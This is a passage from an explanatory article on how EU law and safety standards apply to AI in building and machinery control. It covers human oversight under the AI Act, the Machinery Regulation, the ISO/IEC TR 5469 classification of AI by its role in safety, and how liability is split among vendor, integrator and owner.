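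Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, so having a person present is not enough. A maker has not complied if its stop button fails or its screen hides readings the operator needs. Human oversight is also not the only safeguard in either text. The agencies want alternative sensors, safe operating limits and automatic return to conventional control, none of which depends on an operator's attention. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI to be robust and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

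This reply is good but incomplete, because neither text defines "effective" in measurable terms, such as a maximum time for a takeover or a minimum share of planted faults that an operator must catch. An owner whose operator approves every command within two seconds could probably still produce all the required paperwork. Regulators could fix this by asking for the results of timed drills. Until they do, owners who want to know whether the oversight works will have to run the drills voluntarily.

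### Machinery that learns

Many fans, pumps, powered doors and escalators count as machinery under EU law. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, an outside body must assess safety components before sale if they use machine learning and their behaviour can evolve.

This rule would not cover the controller at Trane's sites. The controller retrained itself every day, so its behaviour evolved, but its job was to save energy, and other equipment provided the protection. The rule would cover a learned cut-out that decided when to stop a fan. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that its maker trained once and then froze.

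The July amendment also took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council listed the parts of the Act that these requirements must reflect, including the design rules (which contain Article 14), record-keeping and incident reporting. The list omits Article 26, which requires a competent overseer to be assigned. The owner of an AI-controlled escalator may therefore have no such duty under either law, although the owner of a lift with AI-timed doors will. General workplace safety law may fill the gap.

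### Safety standards for AI

Anyone assessing a cut-out that relies on machine learning needs a standard to assess it against. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary business computing, and AI may not meet the strict safety standards that operational technology requires. IEC 61508, the source of the failure calculations for interlocks, is little help because its 2010 edition mentions AI mainly as a way to correct faults. It recommends against that use at all but the lowest of its four safety levels.

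ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, classifies AI by its role in safety. The roles range from making decisions inside a safety function to operating outside it, where designers have separated the two well enough that the AI can't affect the safety function. The report also sorts AI techniques into three groups: those that existing safety methods can show to be dependable, those for which engineers can work out extra checks, and those for which no adequate method is known.

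An LLM would probably belong in that last group, so a building designer should aim for full separation. The report contains no requirements that an inspector could enforce, but a planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to include them.

### Who answers when three parties share control

Suppose an office owner buys a comfort agent from a vendor. The integrator (the contractor who connects the agent to the BMS) also gives it a tool that can close the lift doors, and a door later closes on someone.

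The AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", normally the company that sells the AI under its own name. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that this includes vendors outside the EU. But anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. Here that is the integrator, though it would be the owner if the owner's staff had added the tool.

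The original vendor must then help the new provider by handing over technical documents, disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. The European Parliament and Council spelled out this duty in July and made breaches punishable by fines. A vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Vendors will surely put this exclusion in their contracts, so an integrator should check for it before connecting an agent to anything that can hurt people.

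The vendor may also not know that its customer is a critical entity. The European Commission notes that such operators need not disclose their status and can instead require compliance with the high-risk requirements in the contract. An operator that neither discloses its status nor requires compliance could end up with an unsuitable fire-alarm controller.

For comfort systems, the Act settles almost none of this, so the contract has to. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to agree on everyone's role in advance and to require vendors to report any sign that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action. Owners should also keep the power to switch AI features off. A fair way to divide the rest is to make each party answer for the failures it is best placed to prevent:

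| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model and its updates | Known faults, and notice before each new version |
| Integrator | Which equipment the agent can command | Limits, priority levels and a tested fallback at handover |
| Owner | Whether to use the AI, and who supervises it | Trained staff, regular drills and interlock tests |

The contract should also name the person who can change a limit after handover, because all three parties will have reasons to loosen one.

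None of these arrangements binds a person hit by a door. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and an injured person can claim compensation from its maker for harm caused by a defect without proving negligence. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so a business tenant whose servers overheated would have to rely on the lease, an insurer or an ordinary negligence claim.
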